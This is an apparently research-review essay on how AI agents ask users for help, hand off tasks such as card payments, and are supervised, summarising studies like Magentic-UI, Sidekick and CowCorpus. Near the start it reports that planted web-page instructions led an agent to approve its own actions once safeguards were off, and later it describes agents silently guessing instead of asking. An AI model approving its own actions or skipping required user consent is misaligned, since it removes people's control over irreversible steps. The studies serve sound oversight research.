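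Two other mechanisms involve the user earlier. Before starting, the Orchestrator asks about anything unclear in the request and shows a plan, which the user can edit and must accept. During the task, an "action guard" decides which steps need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Some clicks are irreversible, so a second model judges whether each click needs approval.

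Such approvals are useful only if the agent can't give them itself. When Mozannar and colleagues disabled the safeguards, instructions planted in web pages got the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. None of their 24 attack scenarios worked with the safeguards on.

### Simulated help with research questions

Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of a user's help by having a second language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research puzzles with one correct answer each. The simulated user had no tools, but it commented on the plan, answered requests for help and supplied an answer if the agents produced none.

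| Condition | Correct answers | Tasks in which the team asked for help | Requests in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | – | – |
| User played by a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| User played by the same model, with notes on the solution | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Accuracy with the informed user rose by 21.6 percentage points, but the team asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Even if every request had corrected a wrong answer, the requests would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must come from the user's comments on plans and from the 18% of tasks in which the user supplied the final answer. The notes often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal it, but the simulated user did so in 6% of the tasks where the team gave its own answer.

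Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time. But they can also misread the question, reply an hour later or give bad advice, so the true value could be lower. Because every question had one correct answer, the experiment couldn't test whether the team noticed choices that depend on taste.

### Twelve people running three tasks at once

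Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes.

Six of the 12 participants thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a cart, which they could easily undo. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague, such as asking about their budget before recommending restaurants. Raising or lowering the overall number of interruptions would therefore have fixed only one of these complaints.

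Preferences also varied between people. Two participants would accept more approvals than necessary so that nothing important happened without them. Two preferred to answer several questions in one interruption. Three found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change.

A correct request for the user to take over didn't guarantee a successful handoff. Two participants took over to solve a CAPTCHA, but the site still refused them. Four easily understood the state of a task when they returned to it, but two found this hard. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial source and trusted the result anyway. The researchers chose the tasks and the participants were new to the system, so the counts are weak evidence of how common these reactions would be in daily use.

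### How often newer models ask

The models in these tests, GPT-4o and the early Operator, are now well out of date. Later models carry out tasks far more reliably, but they still often fail to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven later models on 130 incomplete requests in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. Each model received a log of 3,051 past events from an invented user's life. The models could get some of the missing details from the log, such as the user's usual restaurant, but needed to ask the user for others, such as how many people were coming tomorrow.

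In this test, recall is the share of the user-only details that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its requests for information that covered a user-only detail it had not already asked about.

| Model | Required actions completed | Tasks fully correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
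| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

The best model completed tasks such as making a reservation more than 90% of the time, but asked for fewer than half of the details it couldn't have known. These figures aren't comparable with Morae's, which are based on the step at which an agent stops.

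Ning and colleagues read failed runs by two of the models and found two errors that kept the agents from asking. In a "silent default", the agent never treats the missing detail as a decision. Asked to book a round trip with no dates, one agent left the dates the app had already filled in. In a "silent guess", the agent identifies the missing detail but guesses it without asking. One model often raised the possibility of asking in its written reasoning, then guessed. Morae's self-questioning addresses the first error. Its procedure also addresses the second, because a "yes" to any of the questions leads to a pause once the agent has enough detail. The model could still guess by answering "not important and proceed".

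Agents asked the user 2.3 times as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable. They seem more likely to ask when they meet an obstacle on the screen than when the request leaves something out. Both of Mara's £38 trains are available, so her agent would not meet such an obstacle.

Models also differ in when they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three slightly older models on office work with details missing from the instructions, using 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The details were missing from the start, and by the midpoint a user may have left. Asking halfway through makes sense when the choice only appears then, such as when an agent finds two trains at the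 same price.

### Correct results without a question

Tests that check only the final result can miss cases where an agent should have paused to ask the user. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives computer-use agents images from the user's point of view and includes 28 tasks in which the agent needs to clarify which item the user means. Four models reached the correct result in 78 of 112 runs of these tasks. A review of those 78 runs found that in 69, the agent had guessed while at least two items still fitted the request. Only three of the 78 successes followed a clarifying answer.

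The opposite mistake is to mark a correct pause as a failure. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 74 web tasks in the words of different invented users, some of whom wanted to review a draft before the agent sent anything. One cautious user wanted a fixed price confirmed before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the simulated user gave it five out of five, but the automatic checker recorded a failure because no offer had been sent. Such requested stops made up 11.2% of the runs that scored worse than with the original instruction.

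A benchmark also needs a definition of asking. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) counts a request for approval only if it names a specific action and the log shows that the agent stopped before taking that action. Neither "Shall I continue?" nor a question about a missing time or budget qualifies. This separates confirmations from clarifying questions, which an agent may handle quite differently.

Test results also depend on how the simulated user replies. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes words such as "black" or "leather" from shopping requests. If the agent asks for clarification, it receives the complete original request, so even a vague question could recover every missing detail. The simulated user in *LHAW* (2026) answers only questions about the removed details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement, so the wording of the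 question matters.

### Making agents ask more

Ning and colleagues added a phase before the task in which the agent looked for gaps that the user's history couldn't fill and asked about them. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and the share of fully correct tasks rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, so more than half of what it asked for was unnecessary or repeated.

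Li and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-6 Astra and found no benefit. When they required the model to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the rewritten tasks went from 0.434 to 0.421, where 1 means it met every requirement. On the original instructions for tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user's answers added conditions the checker didn't expect.

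The two results are compatible because the failures had different causes. Ning and colleagues removed details on purpose, so a good question could often prevent a failure. In the other benchmark, about 60% of the runs that lost points did so because the agent acted on something the user had said and still got it wrong. Only 17% lost points solely over things the user never mentioned. The instructions also differed, which matters because an agent that must ask a question can comply by asking a useless one. Across the nine models in the main experiment, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out.

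*SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks where submitting a form would do harm. The researchers copied each run at the final review page. In one copy the agent continued, and in the other it first had to say whether the action should go ahead as it stood. No user was involved. Asking the question reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered performance on harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

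Most of that benefit came from cases where the warning sign was on the review page, where harmful submissions fell by 17 to 27 points. The question made almost no difference when the agent had read the crucial fact several steps earlier, in the email containing the request. Mara's agent might therefore spot a sold-out notice beside the Pay button but miss that the page lists Saturday instead of the Friday she asked for. Repeating her original conditions next to the final check might help, though the experiment didn't test that.

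### What simulated users and marked steps leave out

A simulated user replies as soon as the agent asks, but a real user booking a flight may be in a meeting, and the fare may be gone when they get back. Morae's test gives full credit to an agent that asks at exactly the marked step, even if the user left ten minutes before that step and an earlier question would have reached them.

The tests count unnecessary questions but can't measure how much they bother users. With the extra phase, Claude Sonnet 5 turned to the user 137 times per 100 tasks instead of 24, and completed about 15 more tasks correctly. If each of the 113 additional interruptions took 1.5 minutes, as in the earlier example of a handoff, the user would spend almost 12 minutes for every extra success. The burden may be much lower because these questions come right after the request, while the user is still there, but measuring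 it would require a study with people.

Simulated users also answer too well. Ning and colleagues found that 96.6% of their simulated user's replies matched the invented user's profile and answered exactly what the agent had asked. Real people misread questions, change their minds and press Approve to dismiss a message. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which 451 people replaced the simulated customers in a test of customer-service agents. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. An agent that does well with simulated customers may have needed to ask less than it would with real ones.

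Researchers can collect some of the missing evidence with simple survey questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) surveys its human participants on whether the agent asked too few, too many or about the right number of clarifying questions, and on how much effort answering took. But those ratings would come from people who had set time aside for the agent. To learn how much a badly timed question disrupts users, researchers would have to give participants other work to do and measure that work as well.

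## Experiments on returning to an agent's work

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people arithmetic problems to solve while an agent filled in a spreadsheet for them, and scored both tasks. Mara is in a similar position when she writes her report, glances at the booking now and then, and has to work out each time what the agent has done.

### A window, a pause and a replay

Sidekick runs alongside a computer-use agent and never clicks or types anything itself. While the user is busy elsewhere, a small window stays on top of their other windows and shows a one-sentence summary of what the agent is doing, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour.

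A second model chooses the colour by comparing screenshots from before and after each action. It counts the action as an error if nothing changed or if the result doesn't match the goal. The window turns from green to yellow at the fourth error in a row, to orange at the seventh and to red at the ninth, when Sidekick also pauses the agent. The researchers based these limits on errors they saw while developing the prototype.

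When the user returns to the agent's window, the agent waits while Sidekick summarises what the agent did in the meantime. The summary can be written or spoken. In the spoken version, a voice describes the steps as screenshots of them appear with the clicks marked. Afterwards, coloured marks on the screen show the agent's actions, from green for earlier ones to blue for recent ones. If the user stays to watch, Sidekick reads out the agent's reasoning and adds clicking and typing sounds.

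### Arithmetic and a spreadsheet

Participants played a teaching assistant who had to enter students' scores while their own arithmetic assignment was due. They added and subtracted two-digit numbers in a browser. Behind the browser, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied scores from a reference table into three columns of 16 cells. The researchers instructed the agent to introduce two random errors after filling each column.

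A correct cell earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 12, and a blank one scored nothing. Each sum earned one point if correct and lost one if wrong. Chang and colleagues set the penalty for wrong cells this high because people in pilot tests had overlooked errors when the penalty was lower.

Each participant completed eight 8-minute sessions. They did both tasks alone in the first and last sessions. In the other six, they used each of three interfaces twice, in varying order. One was an ordinary chat with the agent's messages, another added a small window with short text summaries and a colour that never changed, and the third was Sidekick.

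| Average per session | Alone | Chat | Chat and text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115 | 148 | 139 | 162 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Time per check on the agent | – | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 8.6 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

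People left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with either alternative, and they did no worse at arithmetic. Their total score was significantly higher than with the text window, but the 14-point lead over chat was not statistically significant (p = .079). The paper's abstract reports a significant improvement in multitasking over both alternatives, which is true for the spreadsheet but not for the two tasks together.

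The interfaces didn't differ reliably in the number of switches or the time per check. Checks were about a third shorter with Sidekick than with chat, so a larger study might find a reliable difference. Participants found Sidekick more helpful for multitasking and said it made errors easier to notice in time, but they didn't trust it more. Chang and colleagues suggest this was because the agent kept making mistakes whichever interface people used.

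### Why the text window did no better than chat

The text window showed a summary of the agent's progress, but people who had it scored no better than those with chat alone. Their scores were also not significantly higher than their own scores from working without an agent (p = .075).

One reason is that people had to stop calculating to read the text. One participant said it was impossible to do both at once, and another said that without colour changes it took longer to tell whether something was wrong. A colour change can catch someone's eye while they are calculating, but a new sentence looks much like the one it replaced.

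The text window may also have falsely reassured people. One participant said that the unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Under the scoring rule, the average scores imply about 32 correct cells out of 48 with the text window, 36 with chat and 38 with Sidekick. People with the text window seem to have left about as many errors as those with chat but finished fewer cells, which could happen if they didn't notice that the agent was stuck. The difference between chat and the text window could still be due to chance.

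Sidekick's extra signals also bothered some people. One preferred plain chat because too much was happening at once, and suggested a simple colour cue that appeared only on demand.

### What the replay contributed

Chang and colleagues tested the colours, thumbnail, automatic pause, narration and replay together, so the effect of the replay alone is unknown. Participants praised the colours most often. In the interviews, 21 mentioned them, compared with 19 for the short summaries, 13 for the marks on recent actions and 12 for the thumbnail.

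But the colours may have missed many of the planted errors. Entering two wrong scores takes only a few clicks and keystrokes, and the window stayed green through the first three consecutive errors. The checking model could also judge an action by the agent's current subgoal, and a wrong score that the agent typed on purpose meets that subgoal. The researchers don't report how often the colour changed after a planted error. If it seldom did, participants must have found those errors some other way, perhaps from the replay or by reading down the column. One participant said the replay was good for seeing what the agent had edited.

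Chang and colleagues also didn't measure resumption lag. They timed each check from opening the agent's window to leaving it, so a short check could mean that someone understood quickly or barely looked.

Participants also initiated most of the returns in this experiment. The agent stopped for help only after nine errors in a row, so the study tested supervision more than handoffs. The spreadsheet was also easy to return to, because participants could check it against a table of correct scores beside it. When Mara opens the railway's payment page, she can check it only against her memory of what she asked for.

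### Comparing the request with the page

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, tried showing the state of the task instead of the agent's steps. Their prototype, TaskVM, lists what the user wants, what the agent must leave alone and what the applications currently show. If a user asks an agent to postpone a project briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and team announcement have to change, but a flight booking must stay as it is. TaskVM also marks which actions the user can reverse, which can only be offset by a further action, and which are final. For Mara, it might list "Friday 16 October" as the date she wants and "Saturday 17 October" as the date on the page.

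Thirty-seven people, most new to such agents, used both TaskVM and a chat interface with a view of the agent's screen. Both interfaces showed recordings of the same agent runs, so the same errors appeared at the same moments. At a scripted point, participants had to step in and change some details without changing others.

| | Chat | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.36 | 5.54 |
| Felt control over recovery, from 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 5.56 |
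| Median time to intervene | 65.7 s | 85.3 s |
| Correct at the point of intervention | 12 of 35 | 12 of 35 |
| Correct by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| People who used rollback | 2 | 11 |

The differences in trust and felt control were reliable, but the difference in time wasn't. Yang and colleagues take the equal success rates as a sign that the recordings gave people equally good chances to intervene in both interfaces. People therefore felt more in control with TaskVM even though they were no more successful at correcting the agent.

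Trust rose even though the agent behaved identically in both conditions. An interface that makes Mara trust her agent more therefore does not always help her, since the ticket may still be for Saturday. TaskVM may also have helped people judge their own knowledge. They overestimated how much they knew about the task by 13 percentage points, compared with 26 in chat, but Yang and colleagues report this only descriptively, from a few dozen answers.

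### Checking finished answers

A replay of everything the agent did may contain far more than the user needs. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 recorded runs by web agents and marked the steps a person would need to check the answer. The average run had 12.3 steps on 5.2 pages, but only 3.1 steps on 2.2 pages were needed. The rest included scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

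Their system picks out the pages that matter and opens them as the agent left them, with its filters and search terms in place and the relevant details highlighted in red. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong city, the user can see the city in the search box and correct it. In the researchers' test, the system missed about one in seven of the pages a person would need.

Fourteen people then checked eight agent answers each, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and an interface with links to the agent's sources and a full log of its steps for the other four. Correct checks took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the other interface, and people found that checking took less effort with HANSEL. When using the other interface, some people repeated the agent's search in a separate browser.

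HANSEL didn't make people reliably more accurate. They got the right answer in 82% of tasks with HANSEL and 75% with the log. When the agent's answer was wrong, these figures fell to 68% and 61%. But people's confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Some only checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted its answer without checking whether those actions were right.

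These participants knew their job was to find errors and had up to five minutes for each task. When they used HANSEL, about a third of the agent's wrong answers still led to a wrong final answer. Someone who has just left a report to type in a card number will probably check the agent's work less carefully.

### Other designs for the user's return

According to *Calm Agent*, a returning user should see the current state of the task, the available actions and anything the agent needs. If the agent can't determine the current state, the display should make that clear. In the paper's prototype, Orvlet, each task shrinks to a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds of inactivity. When Orvlet needs an answer, the question appears there without moving the user's cursor and stays until the user reads or dismisses it. The paper includes no user study, and none of its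 examples (background music, clocks, a software project's popularity and share prices) requires the user to finish a step for the agent.

AgentLens, a system for phones by Kim, Joung and colleagues (2026), varies how much of the screen the user sees. According to *Calm Agent*, the agent works in the background and, when it needs the user, can show the full app, part of it or a newly generated interface. On the railway's site, a partial view might contain only the price and the card fields. That would be easier to read on a phone but could cut off the line with the wrong date. *Calm Agent* warns more generally that a compact display limited to the most common controls can hide a rare but necessary decision.

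*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a package of information for every handoff. It contains the user's original request, the conversation so far, any partial results, the state of the task when the agent stopped, and a short explanation of what the agent was trying to do and why it couldn't continue. A second agent watches the first and prepares this package when it detects a problem, such as the first agent making the same request to a tool three times in a row.

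The evidence for the package is very thin. In Xu's automated runs, the success rate was 76% without the second agent (512 runs) and 84% with it (517 runs). But only three runs ended in a handoff, and one of those succeeded, so handoffs can't explain the increase. The runs also averaged about a tenth of a millisecond, far too short for a language model to respond, and the experiment included only one type of failure. The contents of the package are sensible, but nobody in the study had to use it to take over a task, and Xu leaves user studies to future work.

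### A handoff message for the train payment

Suppose Mara has already chosen the refundable 8:40, and the agent has reached the railway's payment page. The site is holding her seat until 10:10, and the agent doesn't have her card number. She first gets a notification of one or two lines, because Sidekick's participants struggled to read text while they worked:

> Your London train needs a card payment. The railway is holding the seat until 10:10.

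When she opens it, she sees the rest:

> You asked for the cheapest train from Leeds to London on Friday morning.
>
> The payment page shows Friday 16 October, 8:40 from Leeds, one change, one adult, refundable, £38.
>
> (A picture of the page, with the date, train and price outlined.)
>
> You chose this train over the direct 8:10, which costs the same but is non-refundable.
>
> I stopped because the site needs your card number. You haven't paid anything yet, and you can still change the train. After you pay, you can cancel for a refund.
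>
> Please check the site's address and the date, then enter your card details and press Pay. Your bank will send you a code. I can't see the page until you hand it back to me.
>
> If you don't pay by 10:10, the railway will release the seat. I won't book another without asking you.
>
> Open the payment page | Change the train | Stop

If the application keeps taking screenshots, the agent should not promise that it won't see the page. Nobody has tested the whole message, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

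| Part | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline stated once, without a countdown | In pilot tests of an interruption warning, people watched the countdown instead of preparing to resume | Untested for agents |
| Request next to what the page shows | Yang and colleagues: more trust and felt control, but no more correct interventions | Tested only with other features |
| Picture with details outlined | Zhang and colleagues: faster checks, accuracy not reliably better | Tested on finished answers, with live pages |
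| The train she turned down | Morae's users got more of what they preferred when the agent showed them options | Tested before the choice, not as a reminder |
| Reason for stopping | Xu proposes it | Untested |
| What she can still undo | Yang and colleagues: more people used rollback | Tested only with other features |
| What to do now, and who can see the page | Makers of agents give similar instructions | Effect on users untested |
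| What happens if she doesn't answer | Rules for automated cars require a safe fallback | Untested for agents |

The first line reminds Mara of her own goal, like the cues in the interruption experiments. The message leaves out the agent's searches and failed clicks, which she doesn't need in order to decide whether to pay. She could open a replay if something looked wrong.

The application should take the journey details from a fresh reading of the payment page. If the agent recorded Friday but clicked Saturday, a summary based on that record would show Friday, and Mara would have good reason to believe it. A summary taken from the page would show Saturday on the second line, directly below her request for Friday. If the agent misread the page, the picture would still show the day selected, but Mara would have to look at it to notice the error.

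## Recorded sessions of people and agents sharing a browser

In the Sidekick and TaskVM studies, the researchers scripted the agent's mistakes or the moment when people had to step in. Recordings of ordinary tasks show when people choose to step in and whether they then give control back. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* analyses one such collection, CowCorpus, in which 20 people did 400 tasks on live websites with an agent.

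### Five seconds to object

The participants used CowPilot, a Chrome extension (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Before each step, the agent highlights the button or field it wants to use and explains why. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the agent goes ahead. The user can reject or pause the step and take over. CowPilot then logs the user's clicks and typing, and a language model translates them into actions from the agent's own list, such as "click" and "type". When the user presses Resume, the agent continues with that record in its history. In one example, the agent couldn't find a forum called "space" in a long list. The user opened it and pressed Resume, and the agent found the right post.

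The agent never asks for help in this design, so users have to watch it. The recordings therefore contain takeovers that users started, but they can't show how long someone takes to respond to a request.

Huq and colleagues first tried CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites, with three of the researchers as users. The agent alone completed 48% of the tasks, people alone completed 89%, and the two together completed 95%, with people taking 15.2% of the steps. But the agent took the final step in only 52% of tasks, so nearly all of the gain over the agent alone came from tasks that a person finished. People working with the agent beat people alone by less than two tasks, and these users had helped build the system.

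### What CowCorpus contains

The 20 participants were in their twenties, already knew AI agents and received $10 each. Ten of their 20 tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. They chose the other ten themselves. About 58% of the tasks they chose were searches for information, and fewer than 5% involved shopping or booking. None of the set tasks required a payment, so CowCorpus is of little use for studying handoffs like the one for Mara's card.

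| Average per task | Set tasks | Own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps by the agent | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Steps by the person | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Time taken by the agent | 93.1 s | 71.7 s |
| Time taken by the person | 23.9 s | 13.8 s |

The paper also gives totals of 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, but the human total doesn't match the table. With 200 tasks of each kind, the table's averages imply 2,640 agent steps, which is close, but only 500 human steps. People took about 16% of all steps according to the averages and 35% according to the totals. The appendix doesn't explain the difference. The higher human total might count raw clicks and keystrokes before CowPilot cleaned them up, but that is a guess.

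Participants could try each task up to three times and chose which recording to submit. If they tended to submit their smoothest attempt, CowCorpus understates how often people have to step in.

### Measuring when people step in and give control back

An intervention here is an unbroken run of steps by the person. Suppose Mara's booking takes ten steps. The agent does the first five, she does steps 6 and 7, the agent does 8 and 9, and she does step 10. The researchers would calculate four measures:

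- Intervention frequency is the number of interventions divided by all steps, here 2/10, or 0.2.
- Intervention intensity is the number of human steps divided by agent steps, here 3/7, or 0.43.
- Intervention position is the average place of the human steps in the task, where 1 is the end. Here it is (0.6 + 0.7 + 1.0)/3, or 0.77.
- The hand-back rate is the share of interventions after which the agent acts again, here one of two, or 50%.

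A low hand-back rate can mean that people don't trust the agent to continue after they take over, or only that they took over for the last step. For example, a user who takes over only to press Pay, which completes the booking, has a rate of zero. The rate also counts a hand-back as a success even if the agent then undoes the user's work.

### Why people stepped in

Participants stepped in to correct errors, assert their preferences and help the agent through difficult sites. In one case, the agent had chosen a location filter before it finished searching for a product. Some also took over before anything had gone wrong, especially in tasks they had already had to repeat.

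The researchers don't report how common each reason was. Their preferences category also combines two problems that need different remedies. A question from the agent could have helped the toothpaste buyers, who hadn't named a brand. Other users had asked for shoes under $100, and the agent ignored the limit. In that case the agent needed to follow the instruction, because a question would only have made users repeat it.

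### Four styles of sharing control

The researchers used the four measures to sort the participants into four groups.

| Style | When they step in | What happens to control |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom, usually late | They tend to keep it and finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often and at length, fairly late | They alternate with the agent |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | The agent usually works to the end |
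| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | They consistently give it back |

These styles suggest different designs. Someone in the takeover group may want the agent to leave the page ready for them to finish the task, while someone in the collaborative group needs it to notice their changes. But the method always produces as many groups as the researchers request, and they requested four from 20 people. The recordings also come mostly from low-risk searches. Mara might leave the agent alone while it compares trains but watch every click once it reaches the payment page.

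### Predicting the next intervention

The researchers then trained models to predict, before each agent step, whether the user would step in. The model receives the earlier steps, a screenshot, the page's structure and the agent's proposed action, and outputs either "ask user" or "agent continue". The test compares these predictions with what the user actually did, whereas Morae's test compared pauses with annotators' judgements. The researchers left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to predict.

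The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4%, but these figures are percentage points, and the untrained models were a weak baseline. Gemma 27B, for example, asked at nearly every step before training and scored 23.9%. After training, it scored 85.3%. A program that never asked would also score 85.3%, because people let the agent continue at 214 of the 251 steps in the test. The counts in this table were calculated from the paper's published percentages.

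| Predictor | Times it asked | Interventions caught, of 37 | Step accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0 |
| Always asks | 251 | 37 | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 16 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.303 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 0.681 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 0.681 | 0.262 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 0.741 | 0.147 |

The timing score is more informative than step accuracy because it depends on how close the model's questions come to the interventions. For each intervention, the paper defines it as

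σ(c − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The value of c is 1 if the model asks at the exact step and 0 if it doesn't, and d is how many steps too early each needless question came. If Mara takes over at step 6 and the model asks only then, it scores 1. If it also asks at step 4, it scores 0.75, and if it asks only at step 4, it scores 0.42.

A model that never asked would score 0.68 by this formula, more than twice the best result in the table, yet the paper reports a score of 0 for it. The researchers presumably applied another rule that they don't state, so the printed formula can't reproduce their scores.

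The trained model leads Claude 4 Sonnet by only 0.010. With 37 interventions in the test, one more perfectly timed question could raise a score by almost three times that amount. The trained model's clearer advantage is that it interrupts less often. Half of its questions came at a step where the person intervened, compared with 18% of Claude's. Claude caught four more interventions but asked 51 more questions, or about 13 for each extra intervention caught. If each question took 1.5 minutes of the user's time, as in the earlier handoff example, catching an extra intervention would have to save more than 19 minutes to be worthwhile. All the models compared are now old, and the trained one still missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

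The score also penalises a question more heavily the earlier it comes. That makes sense if the aim is to imitate when people took control, but they may have done so later than they would have liked. Someone who objects to a brand of toothpaste at step 6 might have preferred a question at step 1, when the penalty is highest.

### PlowPilot and the 36.8% improvement

The researchers built the prediction model into the agent and called the result PlowPilot, which prompts the user only when the model predicts an intervention. They invited the original 20 participants to repeat the procedure with PlowPilot, and four returned. They then recruited 12 people who had used neither version.

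The 16 people's ratings on six questions about matters such as effort, control and speed averaged 36.8% higher than the original participants' earlier ratings of CowPilot. For example, the average rating for whether the agent had made them faster rose from a neutral 4.05 out of 7 to 5.25.

The study did not randomly assign participants to the two versions. Twelve of the 16 had never used CowPilot, so most of the comparison is between different people at different times. The researchers pooled the new and returning participants because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. A test comparing 12 people with four could easily miss a real difference. For two of the six questions, the paper reports only that p was above 0.01, which might be below the usual threshold of 0.05.

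The paper attributes the gains solely to predicting interventions, but PlowPilot also asked for attention much less often. People might have liked an agent that asked just as rarely, but at random moments. The researchers didn't test one, and they don't report whether people completed more tasks correctly with PlowPilot.

### Working at the same time as the agent

CowPilot's users and agent take turns. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies people who keep working while the agent works. The participants were professional designers using Figma, a design program with a shared canvas, so this is not evidence from a browser agent.

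In the first study, ten designers watched an agent build web pages step by step. They wanted to help at some points, but the agent couldn't distinguish their edits from its own and sometimes reversed them. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening, which would look much like satisfaction in a log.

Son and colleagues then built Cleo, an agent that tracks who changed what and updates its plan when the user's edits call for it. Twelve designers spent up to 100 minutes on a warm-up and two design tasks with Cleo. On another day, they watched recordings of their work and explained their actions. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each beginning with a request to the agent. In about a third of them, the designer worked on the canvas alongside the agent, for example by copying an unfinished element, finishing a job the agent hadn't reached or editing one item to demonstrate a change.

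| What prompted the designer to act | Share of turns | What the designer did |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's work was not good enough | 15.3% | Worked alongside, gave instructions or stopped it |
| The designer thought of a new task for the agent | 15.3% | Gave instructions or stopped it |
| The designer wanted to see or use a result sooner | 14.5% | Worked alongside |
| The agent had understood the task differently | 10.6% | Worked alongside, gave instructions or stopped it |
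| The work was ready for fine details | 9.8% | Worked alongside |
| The unfinished work gave the designer an idea | 4.3% | Worked alongside |

Several of these reasons don't involve a mistake by the agent, so people may want to join in even when agents make far fewer errors.

Designers tended to work alongside Cleo when they had nothing else to do, when they found a change easier to show than to describe, and when they expected the agent to cope. If they had work of their own that mattered about as much as the agent's task, they were more likely to give a spoken instruction. Some noticed a problem and did nothing because correcting the agent seemed too much trouble.

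Concurrent work also suits a canvas, where two people can move different objects and undo their changes. It suits a railway's booking form less well, because the agent may load the next page while Mara is typing in the current one. She and the agent could both add hotels to a shared list, but a clean handoff remains the better design for passwords and payments, where she needs sole control and the agent must not look at the screen.

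The study also gives reason to doubt that people have fixed styles. In about 40% of turns, the same designer both watched the agent and left it alone for a while, returning when their own work became less pressing. The study covered only twelve designers in arranged sessions, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere, but an agent that classifies a user as hands-off one day might be wrong about them the next.

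### How often coding agents ask and users interrupt

No company appears to have published figures on how often its browser agent stops or how often users interrupt it. The large datasets come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers.

| Coding-agent data | Agent or system turns to the user | User interrupts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | More often than users interrupt | About 5% of turns for new users, 9% for experienced ones |
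| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code | 3.0–3.2% of turns | 3.5–5.2% of turns |
| Gomes and McPeak, Cursor | At least once in about 7% of chats | Not reported |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's own product. The second comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In those sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification much less often than Anthropic had reported, and less often than users interrupted it. The studies sampled different users and classified stops differently, so it isn't clear which better reflects ordinary use.

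The figure for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, isn't comparable with the others because it counts whole chats. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a second model that reviews some of the agent's actions before they run and blocks about 4% of those it reviews. The agent can often find a safer way to continue after a block, which means many blocks never reach the user.

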